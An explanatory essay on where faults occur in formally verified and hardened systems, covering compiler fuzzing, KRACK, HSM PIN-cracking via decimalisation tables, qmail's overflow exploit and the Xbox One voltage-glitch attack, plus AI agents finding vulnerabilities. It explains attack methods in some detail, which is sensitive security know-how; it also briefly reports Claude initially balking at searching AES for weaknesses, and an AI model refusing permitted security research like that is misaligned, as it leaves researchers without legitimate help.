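seL4 is a single kernel from an unusually persistent team, and only DARPA's red team has attacked it with results that are public in any detail. Researchers have looked harder for bugs in other verified software. Their targets include a compiler, three systems that store data on several computers at once, the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks and a compression library. They found faults in all of them, so it matters whether those faults were in the parts that somebody had proved correct.

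### Random programs against eleven compilers

A mistake in a compiler can turn a correct program into a faulty one without warning. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of searching for such mistakes with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs.

Nobody knows in advance what a random program should do, so the team compared compilers with each other. Every Csmith program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from its variables. The team built each program with several compilers, ran every version and compared the checksums. If one differed from the rest, the compiler behind it was almost certainly wrong, since the team never saw two unrelated compilers make the same mistake. The method only works for programs that have a single correct result, so much of Csmith's code exists to avoid the 191 kinds of behavior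 that the C standard leaves undefined, such as adding two signed numbers whose sum is too large to store.

The team reported more than 325 bugs to eleven groups of developers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning. Ubuntu Linux had shipped a version of GCC that compiled a test of whether 1 is greater than 255 so that it returned true. Each of the five commercial compilers failed within a few hours. seL4's developers use GCC, so the separate check on the kernel's binary is worthwhile.

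One of the eleven compilers was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that the instructions it produces behave as the C program does. The testers found faults there too:

- Six mistranslations came from the front end, which reads the C code and prepares it for the verified stages. This part of the front end had no proof. In one case the compiled program treated −1 as greater than 1.
- Two faults came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out the limit on the size of a number inside one instruction. CompCert produced numbers that were too big, and the next tool in the chain rejected them.
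- A handful of inputs made the compiler crash.

CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end, partly because of these reports. By early 2011, Csmith could find no mistranslations in the development version, despite about six years of processor time spent on the search.

Csmith's results are unusually fair evidence for verification, because the same people used the same tool on verified and unverified compilers. Csmith found bugs in the middle stages, which optimize the code, of every unverified compiler tested. It found none in those stages of CompCert, which its developers had proved correct. But Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion, so the test didn't cover how CompCert handles them. Csmith also writes its programs at random, so the test doesn't show how CompCert would hold up against a skilled attacker with a goal.

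### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) relied more on human judgment in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They spent more than eight months examining IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. The servers follow a protocol to keep their copies consistent when machines crash or messages arrive late. Programmers often get such protocols wrong, but each team had a machine-checked proof that its code followed the protocol.

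The researchers read the code and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They also built a program that imitates bad conditions by duplicating and reordering network messages, cutting off writes to disk and returning spurious errors. They found 16 bugs.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved state before writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
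| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | an IronFleet script reported success after the proof tool had crashed |

Eight of the bugs were in Verdi, four in Chapar and four in IronFleet. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no bugs in its shim layer.

The shim-layer bugs all arose because the verified code relied on false assumptions about its surroundings. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. One Verdi bug was a security hole that let a client slip extra commands into a single request. The server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but didn't check for them in the client's data.

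Some bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's developers had packaged their proof tool with incompatible library files, so it crashed whenever it started. The script that ran the tool read a line reporting zero errors and stopped before the line that reported the crash. As a result, the script would approve any program, including one that asserted something false.

Fonseca and colleagues showed that IronFleet's specification had a gap by changing seven lines of the server's code to switch off its check for duplicate requests. The altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and that the guarantee they were proving, as they understood it, didn't cover duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues still counted it as a bug, because most programmers who use such a system would expect that protection. Specification gaps are often disagreements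 like this one about what a system should guarantee, which proof tools can't settle.

One bug came close to being in verified code. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server ran a function to list the missed requests, ran out of stack memory, and crashed. Verdi's tools had generated that function from verified source code. The function would have returned the right list with enough memory, but the proof covered only its output, not its memory use.

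The researchers found no mistakes in how the three verified systems carried out their protocols. In a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, they found 12 such mistakes, with at least one in each system. This supports verification, though the comparison is rough because the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users to report problems. The reports covered 555 bugs in total, so perfect protocol code would have prevented only about 2 percent of them. Seventy percent were in data storage and management tools.

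### KRACK

Wi-Fi security failed differently, because the faulty devices were following the standard. In 2017 nearly all protected Wi-Fi networks used WPA2, which combines a handshake, in which a laptop and a router agree on a fresh key, with an encryption protocol that uses the key. Researchers had published security proofs for both. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) reports that nobody had found an attack on the handshake in over a decade, apart from guessing the password. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens then showed how to read traffic without learning the password or the key.

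WPA2 encrypts data rather like a one-time pad. For each packet, the laptop combines the key with a packet number to produce a string of random-looking bits, and XORs them with the data. The same key and packet number always produce the same bits, so the laptop must never use a number twice with one key. The attack, called KRACK, makes it do so:

1. The laptop and the router both know the Wi-Fi password. They exchange random numbers, and each calculates the same session key from the password and those numbers.
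2. The router sends a further message. On receiving it, the laptop installs the key, sets its packet number to zero and sends back a confirmation.
3. An attacker positioned between them blocks the confirmation. The laptop starts sending encrypted packets and counts upward from zero.
4. The router has received no confirmation, so it sends its message again. The laptop installs the same key a second time and resets the packet number to zero.
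5. The laptop's next packets reuse the numbers of its first ones, so the same random-looking bits now hide two different sets of data.

The Soviet printing plant made the same mistake when it duplicated pad pages. An attacker who knows what one packet contains can work out the bits that encrypted it and use them to decrypt the other packet. Reuse can also happen by accident, if radio noise destroys the confirmation. Many Android and Linux devices had a worse flaw, switching to an all-zero key on the second installation.

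The proof for the handshake showed that an attacker can't learn the session key and that the laptop and router are really talking to each other. Both remained true during the KRACK attack. The proof didn't model key installation, so it couldn't rule out installing a key twice. The encryption was secure only if packet numbers never repeated, and nobody had proved that the handshake would prevent repeats. KRACK therefore fell outside the models behind the two proofs, but it still broke WPA2, which was supposed to stop strangers within radio range from reading people's traffic.

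Vanhoef noticed the problem while putting off work on another paper. He was rereading OpenBSD's Wi-Fi code, saw the function that installs the key, and wondered what would happen if it ran twice.

The first repairs didn't work completely. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed both the fix they had suggested and a slightly different one that the standards body had adopted. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, then built the first formal model detailed enough to include the attack. It covers key installation, repeated messages and a power-saving mode that some of the later attacks used. Earlier models of this type usually treated encryption as perfect, but this one lets the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers. Without the fixes, the model reproduces KRACK. Cremers and colleagues proved that, with certain fixes in place, the keys stay secret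 against any attacker who controls the network. The proof covers many attacks that nobody has tried. It helped that they already knew which details had mattered in a standard more than 3,000 pages long.

### An AI model attacks a compression library

zlib is a compression library that programmers have used for decades, with a long history of memory bugs. In 2026 ten AI agents wrote a replacement, lean-zip, in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check proofs about the programs. One of the main theorems states that, for any data *d* smaller than a gigabyte,

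decompress(compress(*d*)) = *d*.

On its own, this guarantee is weaker than it looks, because a program that left the data unchanged in both directions would satisfy it. It also doesn't cover files produced by other programs, which are the files an attacker would send. lean-zip's developers also proved theorems about the compression format.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend spent attacking the library with a Claude agent. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up on learning that the code was verified. That was a sensible precaution, given how reluctant Claude was at first to look for weaknesses in AES. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes, for about 19 hours. It also wrote 48 test files based on known attacks on zlib.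 After 105,823,818 runs it had found two bugs.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. A file with an absurdly large stated size could make the runtime reserve too little memory and then write past the end of it. Every version of Lean at the time had this flaw, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) lists a fix dated 14 April. The other bug was in lean-zip's code for opening archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A tiny file could make the program try to reserve more memory than the computer had, and crash.

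Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. This is partly because Lean prevents many memory errors in any program, whether or not anyone has proved it correct. One weekend of testing also can't rule out much, even with a hundred million runs, because most are small variations on each other.

### AI searches of unverified software

AI models have found far more in ordinary software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found exploitable flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that let attackers crash machines over the network. The search cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Working alone, the model also built an attack on FreeBSD, a related system, that gave a stranger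 on the network full control of a server. It found a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg, which people had tested with many millions of damaged files, though it would probably be hard to exploit. LWN's *Firefox* (2026) reports that one Firefox release fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had found.

Mythos Preview also found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, a result similar to the lean-zip one. Cloud companies use these programs to keep customers on the same computer apart. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, but such languages let programmers switch off the safety checks for code that has to control hardware directly, and the error was in a section where the checks were off.

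The result for curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, was much more modest. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se), curl's lead developer describes a scan of 178,000 lines of code in May 2026. The scan's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs. The lead developer concluded that the excitement about the model had been mostly marketing.

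That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Firefox and OpenBSD results, and curl was an unusual target. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes, perhaps a dozen of them for real vulnerabilities. The developers also put size limits on nearly everything that curl reads, which prevents whole classes of memory errors. So the scan may show that unverified software can become hard to attack if its developers keep searching for bugs and design the code to prevent whole classes of them. But nobody knows how many flaws remain, and more reports arrived while the lead developer was drafting the post.

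Mythos Preview was also much better than Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, at turning flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, but it built working attacks from them only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Firefox's developers had already fixed those flaws in the next release. Even so, defenses that depend on intruders lacking the time or skill to exploit a flaw are now likely to be weak.

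These results don't cleanly measure how much verification helps, because Anthropic spent weeks and large sums on OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the rest, while one blogger spent a weekend on lean-zip. A fair test would compare verified and unverified programs that do the same job, as Yang and colleagues did with compilers, and give the same model the same budget for each.

### Where the faults lay

The studies found 27 faults in systems with proofs, counting KRACK as one. This total excludes CompCert's crashes because Yang and colleagues don't say which parts of the compiler caused them.

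| Where the fault lay | Faults | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code beside the verified part | 17 | six in CompCert's front end, ten in shim layers, one in lean-zip's archive code |
| A layer underneath that the proof took for granted | 4 | two in CompCert's processor description, Verdi's stack crash, Lean's runtime |
| A requirement missing from the specification or model | 3 | IronFleet's duplicate requests, a Chapar check that tested the wrong thing, KRACK |
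| The verification tools | 3 | all in IronFleet |
| Verified code that contradicted its own proof | 0 | |

The zero in the last row is encouraging for seL4, whose own list of unproved parts, such as boot code and hardware, falls mostly in the first two rows. But that zero depends on how hard people looked for bugs, and a mistake in a proof checker could undermine it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated this risk by getting Lean to accept a false proof.

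Developers know how to deal with most of the faults in the first row. They can extend the proof, as CompCert's developer did, or test the code around the verified part. In the distributed systems, that code was typically only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found. They designed the tests after finding the bugs, so the tests would probably do less well on a new system.

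Missing requirements are harder to find. One of those tests disables parts of a program and checks whether verification still succeeds. If it does, the specification never required the disabled part. This test would have exposed the gap in IronFleet's specification, because the server had a check for duplicates that the tester could disable. It would have missed KRACK, because the vulnerable laptops had no protection against installing a key twice, so there was nothing to disable.

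## Devices and programs that accept very little input

Most of the faults in verified systems were in the unproved code around the verified part, which receives messages and files from outside. Defenders can reduce that risk with a narrow interface, a boundary that accepts only a few simple, fully described inputs. The rebuilt drones had one in front of the flight computer, and some products rely entirely on this approach. It has worked well for devices that pass data one way between networks, and it worked for a long time for the mail server qmail, but it has worked badly for the modules that protect banks' keys.

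### Data diodes

A data diode connects two networks so that data can cross in only one direction. At Australia's OPAL research reactor, scientists need readings from the reactor's control system, but their network must not be able to influence it. *Building and Breaking the Protection Provided by an Optical Data Diode* describes how engineers put a diode between the control system and the scientists' network. Other users install the diode in the opposite direction, so that email and software updates can enter a secret network but nothing can leave it.

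The design is simple enough to describe completely. In the Dutch model documented by van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh (2023), in *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target*, data crosses in four steps:

1. Light arrives from the sending network through an optical fiber.
2. A photocell turns the light into an electrical signal.
3. The signal crosses the inside of a closed aluminum case and drives a light source.
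4. The new light leaves through a single fiber to the receiving network.

The sending side of the diode has a light source but no detector. If an attacker who controls every computer on the receiving network shines light back up the fiber, nothing will turn it into a signal. A firewall has the hardware to send data both ways and relies on software to block return traffic, so a bug can open the return path. The diode has no software, firmware, programmable logic or memory, so an attacker cannot reprogram it.

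A diode also closes the timing channels that seL4's proofs don't cover. If a gateway let only acknowledgments back, a spy on the secret side could still send a message by delaying some of them. A diode returns no acknowledgments, so the sender never learns whether a file arrived, and many ordinary network protocols won't work across it.

The argument depends on the physical parts behaving as described. For instance, many light-emitting diodes produce a faint current when light falls on them, so somebody has to check the actual component and what it connects to.

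Certification provides that checking. Under an international standard called the Common Criteria, the manufacturer writes a security target, which is a threat model in a set format, and an independent laboratory tests the product against it. The seven assurance levels measure how thoroughly the laboratory checks the claims, not how much the manufacturer claims. The Fox diode's policy has only two rules: information may flow from the sending side to the receiving side, and it may not flow back. At the top level, EAL7, the manufacturer must supply a formal model of the policy and account for every part of the implementation, and few products are simple enough for that. Arbit, a rival manufacturer, says its diode is one of only two IT products listed above EAL7, at "EAL7+".

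Even the two rules may have been incomplete. The port on the sending side has a second fiber, which carries light back to the sending network so that its equipment can establish a connection. Someone on the receiving network who could switch the diode's power on and off could make that light blink to send a message. The 2023 security target therefore assumes that the receiving network can't control the power supply. *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (Gedrojc, 2010), which covers an earlier model, assumed only a protected location and no other connection between the networks. That model also had a two-way port on the sending side, so the same attack might have worked on it.

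The diode doesn't inspect what it carries, so an infected software update will pass through, and the malware it carries can delete or corrupt files without two-way communication. But the malware can't send anything back through the diode or receive instructions based on what it finds. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, gives this as a main benefit, because an attacker can't easily use one path both to get in and to take information out. In *19.4. Diodes*, the agency also tells agencies to watch the volume of data crossing a diode, since a sudden change may indicate an attack.

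Data can also leave without using the diode. Computers give off radio waves and other emissions, and since the 1990s researchers have publicly studied how malware could use them to send data. Optical fiber reduces electrical leakage at the diode, but not emissions from the computers behind it. People are probably the bigger problem. OPSWAT's *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode* lists ways around the diode, including USB devices, cellular modems and two-way links set up "just to troubleshoot". OPSWAT, which sells diodes, says these are not failures of the diode. That is correct in the sense that they fall outside its threat model, but the secrets still get out. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) warns that protecting the boundary between two networks takes more than installing a diode.

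Little has been published about attacks on diodes, so confidence in them rests less on years of failed attacks than on how little there is to examine. Archer News reports that the security researcher Monta Elkins demonstrated an attack on data diode technology. Two manufacturers, Owl and Waterfall, replied that their products were more complex and not vulnerable, although a diode's main strength is its simplicity. Elkins still recommended using diodes.

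### Commands that are safe one at a time

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant computer that stores secret keys and uses them on request without revealing them. Banks bought these modules because they couldn't trust their mainframes to keep customers' PINs secret from the banks' own programmers. A programmer can ask the module to check a PIN, for example, and gets only a yes or no. More sensitive operations, such as loading a new key, need several employees to cooperate.

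In the early 2000s Ross Anderson, Mike Bond and Jolyon Clulow found that insiders could extract secrets from such modules with permitted commands. Clulow's attack on PKCS #11, a widely used standard for these devices, combines two commands. One encrypts a stored key under another stored key, so that the owner can back it up. The other decrypts data with a stored key. An attacker uses the first command to encrypt key A under key B, then uses the second to decrypt the result with key B and obtain key A unencrypted.

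Anderson's attack on the Visa Security Module exploited a safeguard meant to stop any one employee from knowing a whole key. To set up a cash machine, two people each carried one part of its master key, and the bank's module XORed the parts together. If someone entered the same part twice, the resulting key was all zeros. The attacker could then have the module encrypt the bank's PIN key under that key, as it would for a real cash machine, and decrypt the result elsewhere.

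The IBM 4758 had the highest US government rating for tamper resistance, and Bond's attack did not tamper with its casing. The module protected bank keys with triple DES, but it would also make triple-DES keys with two identical halves, which are no stronger than ordinary DES keys. *Lowering the cost of Bank Robbery* (Clayton, 2002) uses a search speed of 33 million keys a second, at which trying every DES key takes 69 years. But the module would encrypt the same test value under as many new keys as the attacker requested. With 65,536 of these results to compare against each trial, the attacker should find one of the keys in about nine hours. Bond then assembled a full-strength key from known halves and had the module export real keys encrypted under it.

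In each attack, the module's answers became inputs to later commands. A designer who checks every command separately won't find such attacks. A module with 100 commands has a million possible sequences of three, before counting the different data each command accepts.

### Finding a PIN in 15 questions

A single command can also be enough for an attack. *Decimalisation table attacks for PIN cracking* (Bond and Zieliński, 2003) describes how to find PINs using little more than the command for checking them.

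Many banks calculated PINs by a method that IBM had developed for early cash machines. The module encrypts the account number with a secret key and keeps the first four digits of the result. These are hexadecimal, so they can include the letters A to F, which aren't on cash machine keypads. The module therefore uses a decimalization table to convert each hexadecimal digit to a decimal one. In Bond and Zieliński's example, the encrypted account number begins 3F7C, which becomes 3572. If the customer chooses a different PIN, the bank stores the difference as an offset. For simplicity, this explanation first assumes that the customer kept 3572.

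The module let the calling program supply the table, because nobody thought of it as sensitive. A dishonest programmer could replace it:

```
Encrypted digit    0123456789ABCDEF
Normal table       0123456789012345
Attacker's table   0000000100000000
```

The attacker's table turns 7 into 1 and everything else into 0. The attacker asks the module whether the PIN is 0000. A yes would mean the real PIN contains no 7. For this customer, the module turns 3F7C into 0010 and answers no, so the PIN contains a 7.

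Ten such questions, one for each digit, reveal that the PIN consists of 2, 3, 5 and 7. These can be in 24 different orders, which the attacker tries in turn. PINs with a repeated digit can take longer. If there are three different digits, any of them could be the repeated one, which gives 36 arrangements and a worst case of 46 questions. (The attacker can skip the last arrangement, since it must be right if the others are wrong, which makes it 45.)

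A better strategy chooses each question so that yes and no are about equally likely. The first question might be whether the PIN contains a 0 or a 6. Of the 10,000 possible PINs, 8^4 = 4,096 contain neither, so either answer rules out a large share. This strategy took 13 questions to find the PIN 3491 and takes 15 on average. No strategy could do much better, because a yes-or-no question can at best halve the possibilities, and log₂(10,000) is about 13.3.

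| Method | Average questions | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Try every PIN | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Find the digits, then their order | about 24 | 46 |
| Choose each question to split the possibilities | 15 | 24 |
| Use a customer's encrypted PIN and change the offset | 16.5 | 23 |

The last method works on the many modules that accept only encrypted guesses, even if the programmer has no way to encrypt a guess such as 0000. Customers' correct PINs arrive from cash machines in encrypted form all day, and the programmer can intercept one. Suppose that PIN is 1583, and the programmer changes the normal table so that 8 becomes 9. The module now calculates 1593 and rejects the customer's correct PIN, which shows that the PIN contains an 8. The programmer then tries offsets that add one to a single digit of the intercepted PIN. Adding one to the third digit gives 1593, which the module accepts, so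 the 8 is the third digit.

A typical module could check about 60 guesses a second on top of its normal work. In a half-hour lunch break, a programmer could find about 24 PINs by trying every possibility, or about 7,000 with the table attack. At £300 a card, that raises the amount that could be stolen from £7,200 to £2.1 million, though Bond and Zieliński thought one person could withdraw only £30,000 to £50,000 a day. A bank that raised an alarm after three wrong guesses might not notice, because the programmer could make guesses just before a customer's genuine transaction, which would reset the count.

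Bond and Zieliński used the attack to recover PINs from an IBM 4758. The module was mainly meant to stop bank programmers from learning PINs, and the attack used only commands those programmers were allowed to use, so it broke the threat model. The designers had assumed that each yes-or-no answer would rule out only one PIN, but they let the attacker choose the question by supplying any of 10^16 possible tables, with ten choices for each of sixteen positions.

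### Searching the combinations

If a bank uses only the standard table, its module can simply reject all others. The problem is harder for banks with their own tables. Requiring a table to use all ten digits blocks the first two attacks but not the one with offsets, which makes only a small change to a genuine table. Bond and Zieliński recommended that modules accept only tables with cryptographic proof of authorization. They concluded that writing a correct set of commands may be as hard as writing correct code.

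Later results supported that view. Omer Berkman and Odelia Moshe Ostrovsky found ways to expose a PIN with only one or two commands, according to a summary of their work that Schneier quotes in *Attacking Bank-Card PINs*. One of their attacks uses only the command that re-encrypts a PIN as it passes from one bank to another. Every computer that relays PINs between banks needs that command, so it can't be removed. Fixes that change the PIN format are expensive because they can require new cards and changes to cash machines and shop terminals.

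Researchers also began using software to find dangerous sequences of commands. In 2010 Matteo Bortolozzo, Matteo Centenaro, Riccardo Focardi and Graham Steel built a tool that learns which PKCS #11 commands a device supports, searches a model of them for a sequence that reveals a key, and tries that sequence on the real device. Of the 17 commercial devices they tested, nine were vulnerable and the other eight offered severely restricted functions. The researchers also used the tool to find a configuration that was secure in their model and still useful.

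Such a search is much better than checking commands one by one, but it looks for sequences that reveal a whole key. The decimalization attack collects a little information from each legitimate answer without ever extracting a key, so finding it requires measuring how much information each answer reveals.

### qmail and the missing memory limit

Anyone on the internet can send a message to a mail server, so it can't restrict its input to a few commands from bank staff. Daniel Bernstein, who later designed ChaCha20, began writing qmail in 1995 because he was frustrated with Sendmail, the most popular mail server at the time. Researchers announced fourteen security holes in Sendmail in 1996 and 1997 alone.

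qmail's narrow interfaces are mostly internal. Bernstein divided the work among small programs that don't trust each other and communicate in very simple formats. Complicated formats need a parser, code that works out the structure of a message, and Bernstein regarded parsers as a major source of security holes. The 1998 version of qmail was also little more than half the size of that year's Sendmail.

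In March 1997 Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a verifiable security hole in the current version of qmail. *The qmail security guarantee* says the offer excluded attacks that only stop the server from working, as well as faults in the operating system and other outside software. A group of users added a $1,000 prize for one year, but nobody claimed it. By 2007 more than a million mail servers were running qmail, and Bernstein raised his own offer to $1,000.

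*64 bit qmail fun* (Guninski, 2005), published on 6 May 2005, describes three flaws in qmail. The first is an arithmetic mistake. When a line of text outgrows the memory reserved for it, qmail reserves a new space about one-eighth larger than it needs and copies the text across. qmail stores the size of the new space as a 32-bit number, which restarts at zero after about 4.29 billion. In Guninski's test, the line had reached 4.03 billion bytes, so the new space should have been 4.53 billion bytes. Because the number wrapped around, qmail reserved only 0.24 billion bytes and began copying 4.03 billion into them. An attacker who controls the text that overflows may be able to take control of the program.

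The test needed more than 4 gigabytes of memory for a single process, which the 32-bit computers of the 1990s generally couldn't provide but some 64-bit machines could by 2005. Before the end of May, Guninski had working attacks on a 64-bit machine with 20 gigabytes of virtual memory, including one that gained full control of the machine.

Bernstein denied the claim and didn't pay. The guarantee page now says, "Nobody gives gigabytes of memory to each qmail-smtpd process". The qmail-smtpd program receives incoming mail. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) wrote that qmail had come closest to a security hole with a counter overflow that Guninski had reported. Bernstein said that standard memory limits had contained the overflow, but that the same mistake could easily have been disastrous in another context.

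The other context was in qmail itself. On 19 May 2020, Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) announced a working attack on the first of Guninski's flaws. The security company had looked at many ready-made qmail packages, and all of them limited the memory of the program that receives mail, to about 7 megabytes on Debian Linux. None limited the memory of qmail-local, which delivers the message to the user's mailbox and contains the same faulty arithmetic.

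An attacker could send a message with a header line of nearly 4 gigabytes. The receiving program would pass it along safely, but the delivery program would overflow, letting the attacker run commands as almost any user except root. The target needed 4 gigabytes of disk space and 8 of memory, which was ordinary for a server by 2020. Debian had added a program that should have rejected the strange address used in the attack, but it accepted the address if the sender left off the @ and everything after it. On 16 June Qualys released the attack code, which worked on a default installation of Debian 10.

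Bernstein replied that the assumption about memory had been on the guarantee page for many years, and recommended running every qmail program with a memory limit of about 12 megabytes, which would have stopped the attack. When Guninski asked whether Bernstein had paid the reward, Qualys answered that he hadn't, because he blamed the operating system's startup scripts. Qualys added that any reward would belong to Guninski.

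If the memory limit was part of the threat model, the attack was a bypass. But Solar Designer (2020), in *Short notes on qmail security guarantee*, found nothing in the files that came with qmail saying that safe use required a limit. The qmail website advertised "No random limits." The warning seems to have appeared only after Guninski's report, and it named the receiving program but not the delivery program. Administrators who followed the installation instructions could not have known that they were breaking an assumption. Under the 1997 offer as written, the flaw was a security hole in qmail, and the attack broke the threat model.

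qmail still lasted unusually well. Bernstein released the final version in June 1998, and for years the fatal input was too large for most computers to handle. The flaw became exploitable as computers became able to handle that input, although qmail's code hadn't changed. Dividing the work among separate programs also limited the damage, because the delivery program runs with the recipient's rights and not as root. Bernstein had argued in 2007 that such divisions hadn't helped qmail, and in 2020 they did little for a user whose mail an attacker could read.

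Solar Designer argued that a program is needlessly fragile if its safety depends on a limit that somebody else has to set. Qualys put the limit in qmail itself by adding a four-line check that refuses any request for more than about 268 million bytes of memory, however much the computer has.

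## The Xbox One, unbroken from 2013 to 2026

Unlike a mail server, a games console has to be secured against its own owner, who may want to modify it to run pirated games or cheat in online ones. Manufacturers often sell consoles for less than they cost to make and earn the money back on games, so piracy threatens their business. When Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013, it had to assume that the attacker had bought the machine, could open it and had years to work on it. Nobody publicly took full control of one until March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed how to do it.

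### What Microsoft assumed

Microsoft had learned from its earlier consoles that owners would tamper with the hardware. On the first Xbox, secret startup code passed between two chips unencrypted, and a hacker copied it from the wires. On the Xbox 360, hackers made the processor accept software it should have rejected by sending a brief pulse to its reset pin at the right moment. Others drilled to a precise depth into one of the console's chips.

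Tony Chen, one of the engineers behind the Xbox One's security, described the new design in a 2019 talk. The abstract, Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, says that hackers had modified every earlier console to play pirated games. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an attendee's notes on a version of the talk, gives the main assumptions:

- The only part Microsoft trusted was the main chip. Its features were 28 nanometers across, too small for an owner to alter at a sensible price.
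- Microsoft treated everything else as hostile, including the flash memory, hard drive, disc drive and main memory. An owner could unplug any of these and connect a device that imitated it.
- The attacker could reach every pin on the main chip.
- An attack had to cost more than ten games, or about $600. Microsoft left out attackers who would spend thousands of dollars on the tools that chipmakers use to examine their own products.

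This capability bound includes a limit on the attacker's budget. An owner who wants free games has no reason to spend more on the attack than the games would cost. The reasoning is weaker if one person can attack a single console and share the result, because copying a decrypted game costs almost nothing.

Chen's talk came six years after the console went on sale, so outsiders can't check all of these assumptions against a document from 2013. But some of the defenses were built into the first consoles' chips, and Microsoft couldn't have added those later.

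### Layers that Microsoft could replace

The Xbox One starts up in stages:

1. A small security processor inside the main chip runs the boot ROM, which is code built permanently into the silicon.
2. The boot ROM loads a second program from flash memory, decrypts it and checks Microsoft's signature on it. The second program does the same for the next one, and so on.
3. The later stages start a hypervisor, which runs games and apps in separate virtual machines under a host system.

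Each stage can use only the keys it needs, and those keys become unavailable before the next stage begins. The chip also re-encrypts games before writing them to main memory, so an owner who taps the memory's wires gets only encrypted data.

If a hacker finds a bug in the hypervisor, Microsoft can fix it in an update and change the keys. According to Gaasedelen's summary in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), breaking one version of the software doesn't let an attacker decrypt or run later updates and games. An owner who refuses the update has a hacked console that can't play anything new. Once the update is installed, the owner can't go back, because Microsoft can blow fuses in the chip to make it reject old versions. Microsoft can also block consoles that haven't updated from its online service.

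An earlier exploit, Collateral Damage, took over the core of one virtual machine but not the host system. For that reason, a contributor to crtasm's thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* who had helped write the exploit didn't count it as a proper hack. However, it unexpectedly gave access to unencrypted game files. Other people copied the games, and a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News describes friends getting the console edition of Minecraft to run on a PC. The console's clean record until 2026 therefore applies only to control of the whole machine, since it had already failed to keep its games secret.

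### Protecting the boot ROM

Microsoft couldn't update the boot ROM, so a mistake there would have been permanent. Its engineers kept the ROM's code to about 19 kilobytes of instructions, and nobody has published a software bug in it. But correct code isn't enough against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs the hardware, for example by changing its voltage, so that it skips or corrupts a step. An instruction to stop if a signature is invalid gives no protection when the processor skips it. seL4's proofs have the same limit, since they assume the hardware works.

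Microsoft knew about fault injection from the Xbox 360. The hackers who glitched that console had used its reset pin, slowed its clock and followed its progress through status codes that it emitted while starting. On the Xbox One, Microsoft gave them no usable reset pin and no way to slow the clock, and it blew fuses to turn the status codes off. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years* lists further defenses:

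- The boot ROM pauses 37 times for random lengths of time. These pauses account for about half of the roughly 300,000 instructions it runs, so an attacker can't simply aim at a fixed moment.
- It passes 13 checkpoints and keeps a running hash of its progress. If the processor skips a step, the hash should come out wrong and the console resets.
- It divides its work among 12 restricted regions of memory. An attacker who takes over the code for reading flash memory, for instance, can't reach the rest of the security processor.

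### Two voltage drops

Gaasedelen had never carried out a hardware glitch when he began work on the boot ROM in early 2024. He measured the chip's power use and other electrical signals to work out what it was doing. These were side channels, like the timing differences that had exposed AES keys. One early signal was regular enough to time an attack from, despite the random pauses. He also used AI to write simulators of the boot ROM so he could try ideas without the hardware.

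The finished attack, which Gaasedelen named Bliss, briefly cuts the voltage twice during a single start-up.

The first drop comes while the boot ROM is setting up its restricted memory regions, and it makes the processor leave that task early without switching the restrictions on. The second comes while the boot ROM is copying the beginning of the next program from flash memory, where Gaasedelen has put his own data. This drop leaves some of his data in the processor's registers. The processor treats it as the address of its next instruction and jumps to code that Gaasedelen supplied. If the restrictions had been on, that code would have been confined to one region.

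Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the chance of success at about 1 percent for each drop. Both must work in the same start-up, so the chance is

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

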